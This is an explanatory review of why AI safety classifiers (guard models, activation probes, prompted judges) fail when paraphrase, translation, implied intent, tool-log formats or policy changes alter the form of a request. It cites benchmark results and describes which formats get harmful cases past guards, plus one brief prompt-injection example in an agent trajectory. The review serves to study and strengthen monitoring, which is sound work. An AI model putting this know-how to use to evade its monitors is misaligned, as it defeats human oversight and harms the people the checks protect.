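# Why safety classifiers fail when the task format around a request changes

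## What a safety classifier reads and what counts as a change of format

A safety classifier, or detector, labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use detectors to screen what users type and what the model writes. Many models now work as agents, which call tools, run code and send messages for a user. A detector placed between an agent and its tools can also stop an action before it happens.

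The same harm can reach a detector in many forms. A customer's home address can leak through a chat answer, an email that an agent sends, or one line deep in a long log. A person would recognise the same leak in all three, but many detectors become less accurate when the form differs from the one in their training data.

### From text to action

An employee might type this request to an online shop's assistant: "Send Dana Reed's home address to Jo Cole. Jo doesn't work here, and Dana has asked us not to share it." A detector processes this request in four steps. First, it places the text in a template, a fixed frame of instructions and labels. Second, a neural network converts the filled template into a representation, a long list of numbers. Third, a further calculation reduces the representation to a score, usually a probability of harm. Fourth, the score is compared with a threshold to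 determine the action, such as blocking the request or letting it pass. The three common kinds of detector carry out these steps differently.

A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to label prompts, answers or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set a pattern that later guards still largely follow. Their template has four parts: guidelines that list the forbidden categories, an instruction naming whose messages to classify, the conversation itself, and a description of the output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is the unit of text that a language model handles), and the probability of that token serves as the score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, spell out the arithmetic. They take the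 model's logits *z*, the raw numbers behind its word probabilities, for the two label words only and rescale them:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

With logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the score is 0.82.

A few words in the template can change what a guard judges. Llama Guard switches between judging the user and judging the assistant through wording alone. The template in *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that works while an answer is still being written, restricts the judgment to the assistant's response. If the shop's assistant politely refuses to send Dana's address, the request is harmful but the response is not, so the correct verdict depends on which one the guard is judging. Guards also differ in their last step. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates a short label tied to a policy and escalates uncertain inputs to larger models or to people. The Qwen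 Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one variant that writes its label and another that uses an added classification layer to score an answer token by token.

An activation probe never handles the text directly. It is a small classifier that reads the activations, the internal numbers, of the language model it monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take one vector x_j per token from a layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by learned weights w and averages over the n tokens:

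f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

A sigmoid function then converts the result, plus a constant, into a score between 0 and 1. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. Format can still affect the score. Under plain averaging, twenty harmful tokens get all the weight when they are the whole input, but only a thousandth of it in an input of 20,000 tokens.

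The monitored model's chat template also matters, because whoever builds the probe has to choose which token it reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) chose the last token of the user's message, though no position he tried was best on every dataset. On one held-out dataset, accuracy was 43% at that token and 65% at the final token of the template. On another, it was 71% at the last token of the user's message and 29% at the final token of the template.

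A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to act as a safety classifier. The developer leaves the model's weights unchanged, writes a detection prompt, appends the input and extracts the verdict from the reply. Often there is no score to threshold. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the judge for a grade on a fixed scale and choose the threshold themselves. The scale then becomes part of the classifier, and a judge that uses only a few grades allows only a few useful thresholds.

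*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats guards as routers that can block an input, pass it or defer the decision. Kramár and colleagues build such a router by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides inputs with very low or very high scores, and a prompted judge decides those in between. The router needs scores that match the actual probability that an input is harmful, which accuracy alone does not measure.

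### Measuring the verdicts

In this invented table, a detector scores five harmful and five harmless inputs and blocks any that score 0.5 or above. "Confidence" is the probability the detector assigns to its verdict, so a score of 0.12 means a verdict of "pass" with confidence 0.88.

| Input | True label | Score | Verdict | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.96 | block | 0.96 | yes |
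| 2 | harmful | 0.90 | block | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | harmful | 0.62 | block | 0.62 | yes |
| 4 | harmful | 0.40 | pass | 0.60 | no |
| 5 | harmful | 0.12 | pass | 0.88 | no |
| 6 | harmless | 0.84 | block | 0.84 | no |
| 7 | harmless | 0.34 | pass | 0.66 | yes |
| 8 | harmless | 0.30 | pass | 0.70 | yes |
| 9 | harmless | 0.28 | pass | 0.72 | yes |
| 10 | harmless | 0.08 | pass | 0.92 | yes |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector blocks, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks, here 1 of 5, or 0.20. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are harmful, here 3 of 4. F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful inputs blocked, FP the number of harmless inputs blocked, and FN the number of harmful inputs missed. Here F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

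All of these depend on the threshold. At 0.35 the detector would also catch input 4 without adding false alarms. At 0.25 it would catch no more harmful inputs and would block four of the five harmless ones. AUC does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful input scores higher in 19 of the 25 such pairs in the table, so AUC is 0.76.

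Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formula. It sorts n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

With bins 0.25 wide, the five most confident verdicts in the table have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60. The other five have a mean confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.80. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.22, or 22%. That is poor but not unusual. When Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2024, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and several of the models they plotted made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

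A change of format can worsen one of these numbers without changing another. If the ten inputs arrived as tool logs and every score halved, their order would not change, so AUC would stay at 0.76. But no score would reach the 0.5 threshold, so the true positive rate would fall to zero. An evaluation that reported only AUC would miss this failure.

Averages can also hide changes. Suppose instead that the new format pushes inputs 3 and 6 below the threshold and moves nothing else. The detector misses a harm it used to catch and passes a harmless input it used to block, so its accuracy stays at 70%. The flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the format changes, is 20%. A flip rate needs a baseline because some detectors change their verdicts after trivial edits. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) added a single trailing space to agents' actions, and the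 general-purpose model Llama 4 Maverick changed 4.1% of its verdicts on one benchmark. They subtract placebo flips like these before attributing any changes to format.

### One case, several formats

A flip rate presupposes that two inputs are the same case. Pham and colleagues give this idea a compact notation:

x = Serialize(s, v)

Here s is the case, the underlying harmful or harmless situation. The specification v has six dimensions and describes how to present the case. The detector receives the resulting text, x.

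| Dimension | What can vary | In the address case |
|---|---|---|
| Target judged | user request, answer, whole dialogue, agent behaviour | asking for the address, or disclosing it |
| Interaction structure | single turn, dialogue, tool use, several agents | one message, or a longer exchange |
| Agency | who acts: user, assistant, one agent, a planner with executors | one agent does everything, or one looks up and another sends |
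| Context span | how much the detector sees | the last message, or the full record |
| Policy | fixed list of harms, task-specific rule, user's own rule | a general privacy category, or the shop's own rule |
| Serialization schema | plain text, transcript, JSON log, a framework's trace format | the same email call in JSON or as a shell command |

The employee's request about Dana Reed is the address case as a prompt. As a conversation, it might begin with the employee asking about Dana's last order. He then mentions that Jo Cole, a friend from outside the company, wants to send her flowers. The assistant points out that Dana has asked the shop not to share her address, the employee insists, and the assistant writes the address into a message to Jo. As a tool log, the case contains hardly any ordinary sentences:

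```
get_customer {"name": "Dana Reed"}
  result: {"address": "14 Mill Lane", "may_share": false}
send_email {"to": "jo.cole@example.com", "external": true,
            "text": "Dana Reed, 14 Mill Lane"}
```

The objection is an English clause in the prompt but only the word "false" after a field name in the log. The log therefore contains few of the privacy cues that a detector learns from sentences such as "she asked us not to share it".

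Of the six dimensions, schema is the easiest to vary without changing anything else. Demirkiran and Ernstberger keep the user's request, the history and the label fixed and rewrite an agent's tool call from JSON into a Python call, a shell command or a sentence of prose. A program produces the Python and shell versions and parses each one back to confirm that the tool and its arguments are unchanged. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 were suitable for this conversion, and all of those passed this check.

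Changing other dimensions can change the case itself. Cutting the context span to the last call in the log removes Dana's objection, the fact that makes the email harmful. If the target changes from request to response, the correct label depends on whether the assistant complied. The examples that Pham and colleagues print match even less closely. They pair a harmless answer about giving a good presentation with a log, labeled unsafe, in which an agent deletes a folder of presentations. The notation is sound, but those two texts are different cases, and no detector should treat them alike.

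### When the verdict ought to change

Invariance is worth having only where the correct label stays the same. Chen and colleagues define this condition formally in their study of judges. Let y\*(x, c) be the correct verdict on input x under criterion c. An edit T preserves the label if y\*(Tx, c) = y\*(x, c) and changes it otherwise. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since rewriting a paragraph may leave the correct verdict unchanged while changing two words may reverse it. Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the criterion. For example, a change of tone preserves the label when the criterion is accuracy but can change it when the criterion is politeness.

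A detector that blocks everything is useless, even though its verdict never changes. Chen and colleagues therefore report both how often the verdict holds under label-preserving edits and how often it changes under label-changing ones, and they prove that neither rate constrains the other. With the judges' cut-offs set for high invariance, verdicts held under 94.5% of the label-preserving edits and changed under only 31.9% of the label-changing ones. The seven judges were assessing whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, so the figures do not carry over to harm detection, but the need for both rates does.

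*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of agent cases in which the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are identical but one fact differs, such as whether a policy permits or forbids a transfer. That fact should change the verdict. When asked for an explicit verdict, six language models blocked the action more often with the unsafe fact than with the safe one, by 53 to 73 percentage points depending on the model. A perfect judge would show a difference of 100 points. Dana's "may_share" field is a fact of this kind, since changing it to "true" makes the log harmless without changing its format.

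The two kinds of change are easiest to confuse when the policy changes. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* forbids unauthorised sharing of personal information, including addresses. Llama Guard's original policy covers violence, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and crime, but has no category for personal data. Dana's address is a violation under the first policy but quite possibly not under the second. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to handle such differences by deleting the violated category from the guidelines in some examples and relabelling the same conversation as safe.

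Each safety dataset reflects its own policy on what counts as unsafe, and that policy is often unstated. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the safety dataset Aegis, it scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The model and the texts were the same in both modes, and only the line between safe and unsafe moved. So a detector that does worse on a new dataset may have failed because of the format, or it may be applying a different rule from the people who labelled the data. Testing it on the same case written in different formats can separate these explanations, while comparing F1 scores across two datasets cannot.

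### Shift, environments and ordinary training

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels changes. This is called covariate shift if P(x) changes but the correct label for each input does not, and concept shift if P(y | x) changes. A pure change of format is a covariate shift, while a new policy that the detector has not been given is a concept shift.

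An environment, or domain, is a source or condition of data with a fixed distribution. For example, chat prompts from one company could form one environment, and tool logs from a particular agent framework could form another. For each environment e, the risk R_e(f) is the average loss of detector f on data from e. The loss penalizes predictions that are wrong or made with the wrong level of confidence.

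Developers normally train by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average loss:

minimize over f: (1/n) Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i)

Pooling lets results from large environments hide errors in small ones. If a detector errs on 2% of 900 chat prompts and 40% of 100 tool logs, its pooled error is 5.8%, which looks respectable. The pooled error also doesn't measure performance in any environment missing from the pool.

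ERM also does not distinguish features that determine the label from spurious features, or shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. If every tool log in the pool came from routine office work and every harmful example came from a chat, curly brackets would perfectly predict "harmless", and a detector could reduce its training error by relying on them. That detector would let Dana's address through if it appeared in JSON. Shortcuts like this can arise easily. In Fomin's collection of 18 datasets, many sources are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of those sources is enough to predict the label.

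Domain generalization aims to make a model work in environments it has never seen by training it on several others. One method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. Pham and colleagues distinguish four kinds of unseen environment: a new family of inputs (such as tool logs for a detector trained on prompts), a new schema within a familiar family, a new policy, and a new combination of familiar elements. They list new content separately, such as a type of medical harm that was absent from training. Making a detector less sensitive to format will not teach it to recognize a new type of harm.

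The subject here is ordinary change of format, which is a different problem from deliberate evasion. An ordinary change happens because a company adopts a new agent framework or a customer writes in Portuguese, and nobody chose it with the detector in mind. An attacker watches how the detector responds and searches for inputs that get through. Fomin evaluates the two separately, and the Gemini work suggests that a detector can improve on one without improving on the other. Kramár and colleagues' new probes coped much better with long inputs, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

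## How detection changes with wording, style and language

Rewording is the mildest change of format. For example, the employee could ask for Dana Reed's address politely, curtly or in Turkish. Whether a detector's output stays the same seems to depend a good deal on whether the change is in the text it classifies or only in the surrounding context.

### Rewording the text under judgment

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how paraphrasing affects six open guard models, as a baseline before training them to be more consistent. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model scores a chatbot's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

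One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, did all the preparation. It answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, rephrased each answer several times, and then judged which rephrasings had kept the meaning. It was weak at that last step. Pinneri and Louizos checked it against 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the 301 pairs it accepted as equivalent, 108 fell below the human rating that counted as equivalent, so its precision was 64%. Keeping only its most confident acceptances raised precision to 92% but rejected more than 90% of the genuine paraphrases.

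Some of the published pairs are not paraphrases. In one, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the larger Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so scoring the two differently isn't necessarily an error.

The label-flip rate in this study is the percentage of original answers with at least one paraphrase that scores on the other side of 0.5. The table shows this rate for answers with original scores of 0.25 or below, between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.75 or above.

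| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

The high flip rates in the first column may rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the size of each group, but the percentages match small fractions: 60% is 3 of 5, 35.7% is 5 of 14, 38.9% is 7 of 18 and 53.1% is 17 of 32. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, though it would be odd for every guard's rate to reduce to such a simple fraction. Their average flip rate, 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard, weights the three groups equally, so a few answers could count as much as all the confidently safe ones together. When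 the answers were instead split at a score of 0.5, 59 to 80% of those first scored unsafe flipped, compared with 0.5 to 4.3% of those first scored safe.

Two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked by hand avoid the weak filter. One set contains ways to decline a request. Across all prompts, the larger Llama Guard gave "Due to policy restrictions, I'm unable to answer that" an average safety score of 0.98, close to the 0.999 of the reference refusal. But on at least one prompt, the two scores differed by 0.97. A bare refusal is safe whatever the question was, so this difference is a real classifier error, though apparently a rare one.

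Heavier changes of style caused more errors. When answers were rewritten as pirate talk, legalese, Shakespearean English or melodrama, the label changed at least once for 6 to 49% of the answers that had been confidently labeled safe, depending on the guard. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), when answers were retold as stories, the share of unsafe answers missed rose by 20 percentage points for ShieldGemma and by 12 for WildGuard, another open guard. Bullet points slightly improved every detector in that test, and human judgments of the same answers hardly changed.

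### Rewriting only the user's request

A guard that screens an agent's actions receives the user's instruction as context. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests whether the form of that instruction affects the guard's verdict. Its benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, in which an agent is about to make a tool call in a simulated banking, Slack, travel or office task. Only the instruction is rewritten. The agent's history, the proposed call and the label stay identical to the byte, so a changed verdict cannot come from a disagreement over labels.

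The steps share 58 distinct instructions. Each has five translations (German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic) and six English rewordings: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and long-winded, one casual, and one paraphrased by a person. Names, amounts and dates had to stay the same. Two language models checked whether every version had the same meaning as the original, and people read all of them except the Swahili and Amharic, which nobody on the team can read. For those, the team relied on translations back into English, which revealed four errors in the Amharic, such as "lunch or dinner" where the original had "both lunch and dinner".

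As in *ToolRosetta*, a placebo measures the noise. This twelfth version adds a trailing space and collapses double spaces, and the adjusted flip rate subtracts whatever verdicts change under it:

adjusted flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − flip rate after placebo

TS-Guard, a 7.6-billion-parameter model trained to judge tool calls, changed 9.3% of its verdicts (about 113 of 1,220) when the instructions were in Turkish. Stray spaces, the placebo, changed 4.5% (about 55). The adjusted flip rate is therefore 4.8 points, and only about 58 of the 113 changes count as an effect of Turkish. The correction matters even more for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Without it, gpt-oss-120b would look like the most wording-sensitive guard in the study, because new English vocabulary changed 13.4% of its verdicts. But stray spaces changed 12.7%, so the adjusted rate is only 0.7 points.

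Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards. Four were built specifically for agents, and the rest are general models that share one detection prompt. The table shows eight of the guards. The error columns give the largest shift in any one language, in percentage points.

| Guard | Placebo flips (%) | Adjusted flips, English rewordings | Adjusted flips, translations | Largest shift in false positives | Largest shift in recall |
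|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 (Turkish) | −0.4 (Turkish) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 (German) | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | +0.5 | +2.2 | +5.0 (Amharic) | +1.7 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −1.4 (Amharic) | −7.4 (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +3.6 (German) | −3.1 (Turkish) |
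| Safiron 8B | 0.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −0.6 (Amharic) | −3.4 (Turkish) |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | +3.5 | +7.7 | −7.6 (German) | +2.3 (French) |

Rewording in English had little effect. Averaged over the six versions, it changed no general guard's results by more than 1.4 points beyond placebo, although single versions reached 2.3. Even when flip rates are low, the flips can go mostly in one direction. The polite, long-winded version lowered the false positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B, another small model, by 3.0.

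Translation had a larger effect, which grew as the language got rarer. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the mean adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Amharic is also the only one of the five with a non-Latin script, so its figure may reflect script as well as rarity. Translation most affected the guards built specifically for safety classification, whose training data and prompts are in English.

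The direction of the errors tends to follow the guard's size. Every significant loss of recall, in any language, came from a guard below 10 billion parameters, while the large shifts among guards of 12 billion or more were extra false alarms. A company that serves Turkish speakers is thus more likely to see needless blocking with a mid-sized guard and missed attacks with a small one. The pattern has exceptions. TS-Guard is small but over-blocks in German. ShieldAgent, which blocks 44% of safe steps in English, blocked fewer in every other language with no significant loss of recall. Its verdicts changed more often after translation than any other guard's in the study, yet it made fewer errors, so the flip rate alone doesn't measure harm.

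Changing the language of the user's instruction barely affected frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in either error rate in the three languages it was run on, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had none in any of the five. But when Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemini again with the user's instruction deleted, its verdicts on the original wording matched the earlier ones in all 3,660 paired comparisons. Gemini didn't need the instruction, because the rest of the record contained enough information, so this benchmark cannot show that it handles a Swahili instruction as well as an English one. The language might still matter where the user's words decide whether an action is authorised.

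The flips are also spread unevenly across instructions, which the averages don't show. When one instruction, a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, was given in Turkish, the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Those 26 steps are 2% of the benchmark but account for nearly a fifth of the guard's Turkish flips. Long, numbered lists of tasks caused similar jumps in other guards. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge, because the 1,220 steps come from only 58 instructions.

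The researchers offer two explanations for why translation affects verdicts, both proposed after seeing the results. In about 60% of steps, the agent's history restates the request in English. TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B changed their verdicts more often on those steps, possibly because the English restatement didn't match the language of the translated instruction. Guards that over-block, such as Nemotron 3.5 30B, changed their verdicts more often on steps without a restatement, which would fit a general bias against non-English text. The first pattern is the opposite of what the researchers predicted before the experiment, so it needs a new test.

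### Why the two studies disagree

Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing flipped half or more of the answers that some guards had confidently scored unsafe, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that it had little effect. Part of the gap comes from how they count flips. Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if the guard's verdict changes on any of its paraphrases, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger compare one rewrite with one original. If a guard flipped on 5% of individual paraphrases, independently, about 40% of answers with ten paraphrases each would flip at least once. Pinneri and Louizos also had no placebo, and their highest flip rates come from the groups that are probably smallest.

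The guards also differ in age. Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma date from 2024, and most of the guards in LinguaGuardBench are newer. But the difference in what the guards judge may matter more. Paraphrasing an answer changes all of the text being judged, while translating an instruction leaves the tool call in its original form, usually with an English restatement nearby.

Nobody has run both designs on the same guards. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested two multilingual guards from 2025 that judge the text itself, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, on sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or validated. Some of the sentences were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 9% of these in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written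 in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 1%, 16% and 40% respectively, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless sentences that resembled hateful ones in every language.

AUC does not depend on where the cut-off is placed, so a low AUC means the classifier recognises harmful requests poorly. For the larger Qwen3Guard, AUC fell from 0.84 in English to 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, where 0.5 is chance. Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average AUC in the other nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81 but did not change it in romanised Hindi. Some spread between languages is only noise. In a simulation by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages with 100 cases each and the same true error rate of 10% still showed a gap of about 9 points between best and worst, but the gaps here are several times larger.

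These figures are not flip rates, because the sentences are not exact translations of one another. The guards were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety detection. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small sample of 50 prompts per language. A Qwen guard agreed with human labels on every response in Korean but on only 70% in Swahili. Even with newer training, guards' verdicts evidently still depend on language when the text they judge is foreign. The small effects of translation in LinguaGuardBench are therefore probably due to what the guards were judging rather than to newer training. It is still unclear which explanation holds for English paraphrase.

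### Harm stated and harm implied

A rewording can also remove some of the information that makes a case harmful. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied instructions to simulated kitchen robots. The model controlling the robot turns camera images and a sentence into movements and has no way to refuse. Each task is harmless in itself, such as turning on a stove, but an attached reason makes it harmful. Each reason is written at three levels of explicitness. In the blunt version of one example, the speaker announces a wish to burn the cat's paws. In the direct version, the speaker mentions that the cat perches on the stovetop every evening and that the heat will burn her. In the implied version, the speaker says only that the cat likes to settle there and should learn it isn't her spot.

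Three guards, each set to a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat prompts, scored 51 such reasons. The table gives the percentage flagged. Its last column shows how often human annotators, who did not know the intended level, thought the speaker meant harm.

| Version | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Human annotators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless reason | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Implied harm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
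| Direct | 33 | 0 | 2 | 96 |
| Blunt | 92 | 98 | 94 | 100 |

One of the two robot models in the study completed the task in at least 95% of runs at every level, so it usually carried out instructions that went undetected.

A changed verdict after rewording is a failure to cope with a new format only if the rewording keeps the facts that make the case harmful. If the employee writes that Dana "would rather we kept her address to ourselves" instead of "has asked us not to share it", her objection is still there and the verdict should stay the same. If he omits the clause, the detector no longer has the fact it needed.

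By that test, the step from blunt to direct is mostly a change of format. The speaker no longer announces a motive, but the text still states the injury, and 96% of annotators saw the intent. Much of the guards' failure here comes from using a threshold suited to chat. When Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions, allowing one false alarm, Llama Guard 3 flagged 84% of the direct versions, WildGuard 53% and Qwen3Guard 14%. All three had an AUC of at least 0.98, so their scores already placed the direct versions above the harmless instructions in almost every comparison. The new thresholds are unreliable because each depends on one or two harmless instructions. For example, allowing two false alarms instead of one cut the share of direct-version runs that got past Qwen3Guard and ended in a completed task from 85% to 19%.

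The implied versions do contain less evidence of harmful intent. Annotators missed the intent in 18% of them and also suspected harm in 10% of the harmless controls, so it is rather unfair to compare them with guards held to a 1% false positive rate. At a looser threshold, WildGuard flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about the same rate of false alarms as the annotators, and only 13% of implied-harm runs then ended with the task done and no flag. That is one guard on a small sample, and Llama Guard 3 still let 62% through at its loosest setting. Even so, the near-zero detection rates in the table understate what the guards can detect. Detecting implied harm will require accepting more false alarms, as the annotators did.

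Detection falls less steeply for ordinary chat requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared 647 harmful requests at three similar levels of directness, again with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless chat prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions, 89% of the direct and 40% of the indirect, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 94%, 77% and 15%. The guards probably catch more of the direct versions here than in the kitchen because a chat request names a harmful act, whereas turning on a stove is harmful only for the reason given. Two annotators judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets they checked. But they saw all three side by side and could use the blunt version to interpret the indirect one, whereas a guard receives the indirect one alone.

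Lost evidence cannot be the full explanation, however, because Karne changed Qwen3Guard's verdicts without changing the text. Karne took the average difference between the guard's activations on indirect and blunt versions of some requests, and added it to the activations for other indirect requests. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. Using the difference between indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests instead raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Bluntness itself, apart from any harmful content, pushes this guard towards an "unsafe" verdict. Karne tested only one guard with one kind of intervention, and treats the result as consistent with the flag rates, not as proof of their cause.

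## How detection changes across conversations, tool logs, policies and long inputs

A reworded or translated request is still the kind of input a detector was built for. If the online shop replaces its chat assistant with an agent, the detector instead receives a log of tool calls, which may come with a company rule and may be as long as several books. Some detectors then miss nearly everything they should catch. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the format, because most of the studies also change the cases and the rules.

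### Three tests of existing guards

In October 2026, Pham and colleagues compared existing guards on three benchmarks, none of which asks quite what a chat guard learns to answer.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent trajectories, which are complete records of a task, including the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. Language models generated the trajectories, and five people reviewed the labels. A trajectory averages nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. The guard has to decide whether the whole record is safe, without a rule for the specific task. In one unsafe example, an instruction hidden in the input leads the agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to Discord.

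The second benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, tests whether a classifier can tell if an agent broke a given rule. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, paired 733 records of a web agent's clicks and form entries with 2,195 short rules, such as a ban on submitting a form with mandatory fields empty. Breaking such a rule may harm nobody. The third benchmark, DynaBench, also supplies a policy with each interaction, and the classifier must judge whether the behaviour complies.

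The table gives F1, with ECE in percentage points in brackets.

| Guard | Trained to judge | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | prompts and answers | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | prompts and answers | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | prompts and answers | 8.3 (35.0) | 8.0 (37.6) | 70.4 (15.4) |
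| AgentDoG 4B | agent trajectories | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard-4B | rule violations by agents | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| DynaGuard 4B | user-defined policies | 60.5 (22.0) | 59.3 (45.7) | 75.5 (19.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

F1 mixes two kinds of error, but a very low value on a benchmark of known composition says a lot about recall. If U cases are unsafe and the guard raises FP false alarms, rearranging the formula for F1 gives:

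recall = F1 / (2 − F1) · (U + FP) / U

ATBench has 497 unsafe and 503 safe trajectories, so Llama Guard's F1 of 0.073 means it caught between 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories, if it raised no false alarms, and 7.6%, if it flagged every safe trajectory. For PolicyGuard-4B, the range is 3.7% to 7.4%. Li and colleagues report Llama Guard's recall as 3.8%, or about 19 of the 497. Its precision was 85.7%, but it raised few false alarms only because it flagged so few trajectories.

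A middling F1 can be just as uninformative. A detector that flagged every case would score 66.4 on ATBench and 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench, where 42.4% of the pairs are violations. Llama Guard 3 also scored 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench. Wen and colleagues report its accuracy as 42.5%, almost the same as the share of violations, as expected if it flagged nearly everything. The original Llama Guard and Llama Guard 4 did the same, while Llama Guard 2 passed nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 therefore flags almost every record in one benchmark and almost none in another, so its verdicts are of little use in either. AgentDoG and DynaGuard also score about the same on PolicyGuardBench as a detector that flags everything.

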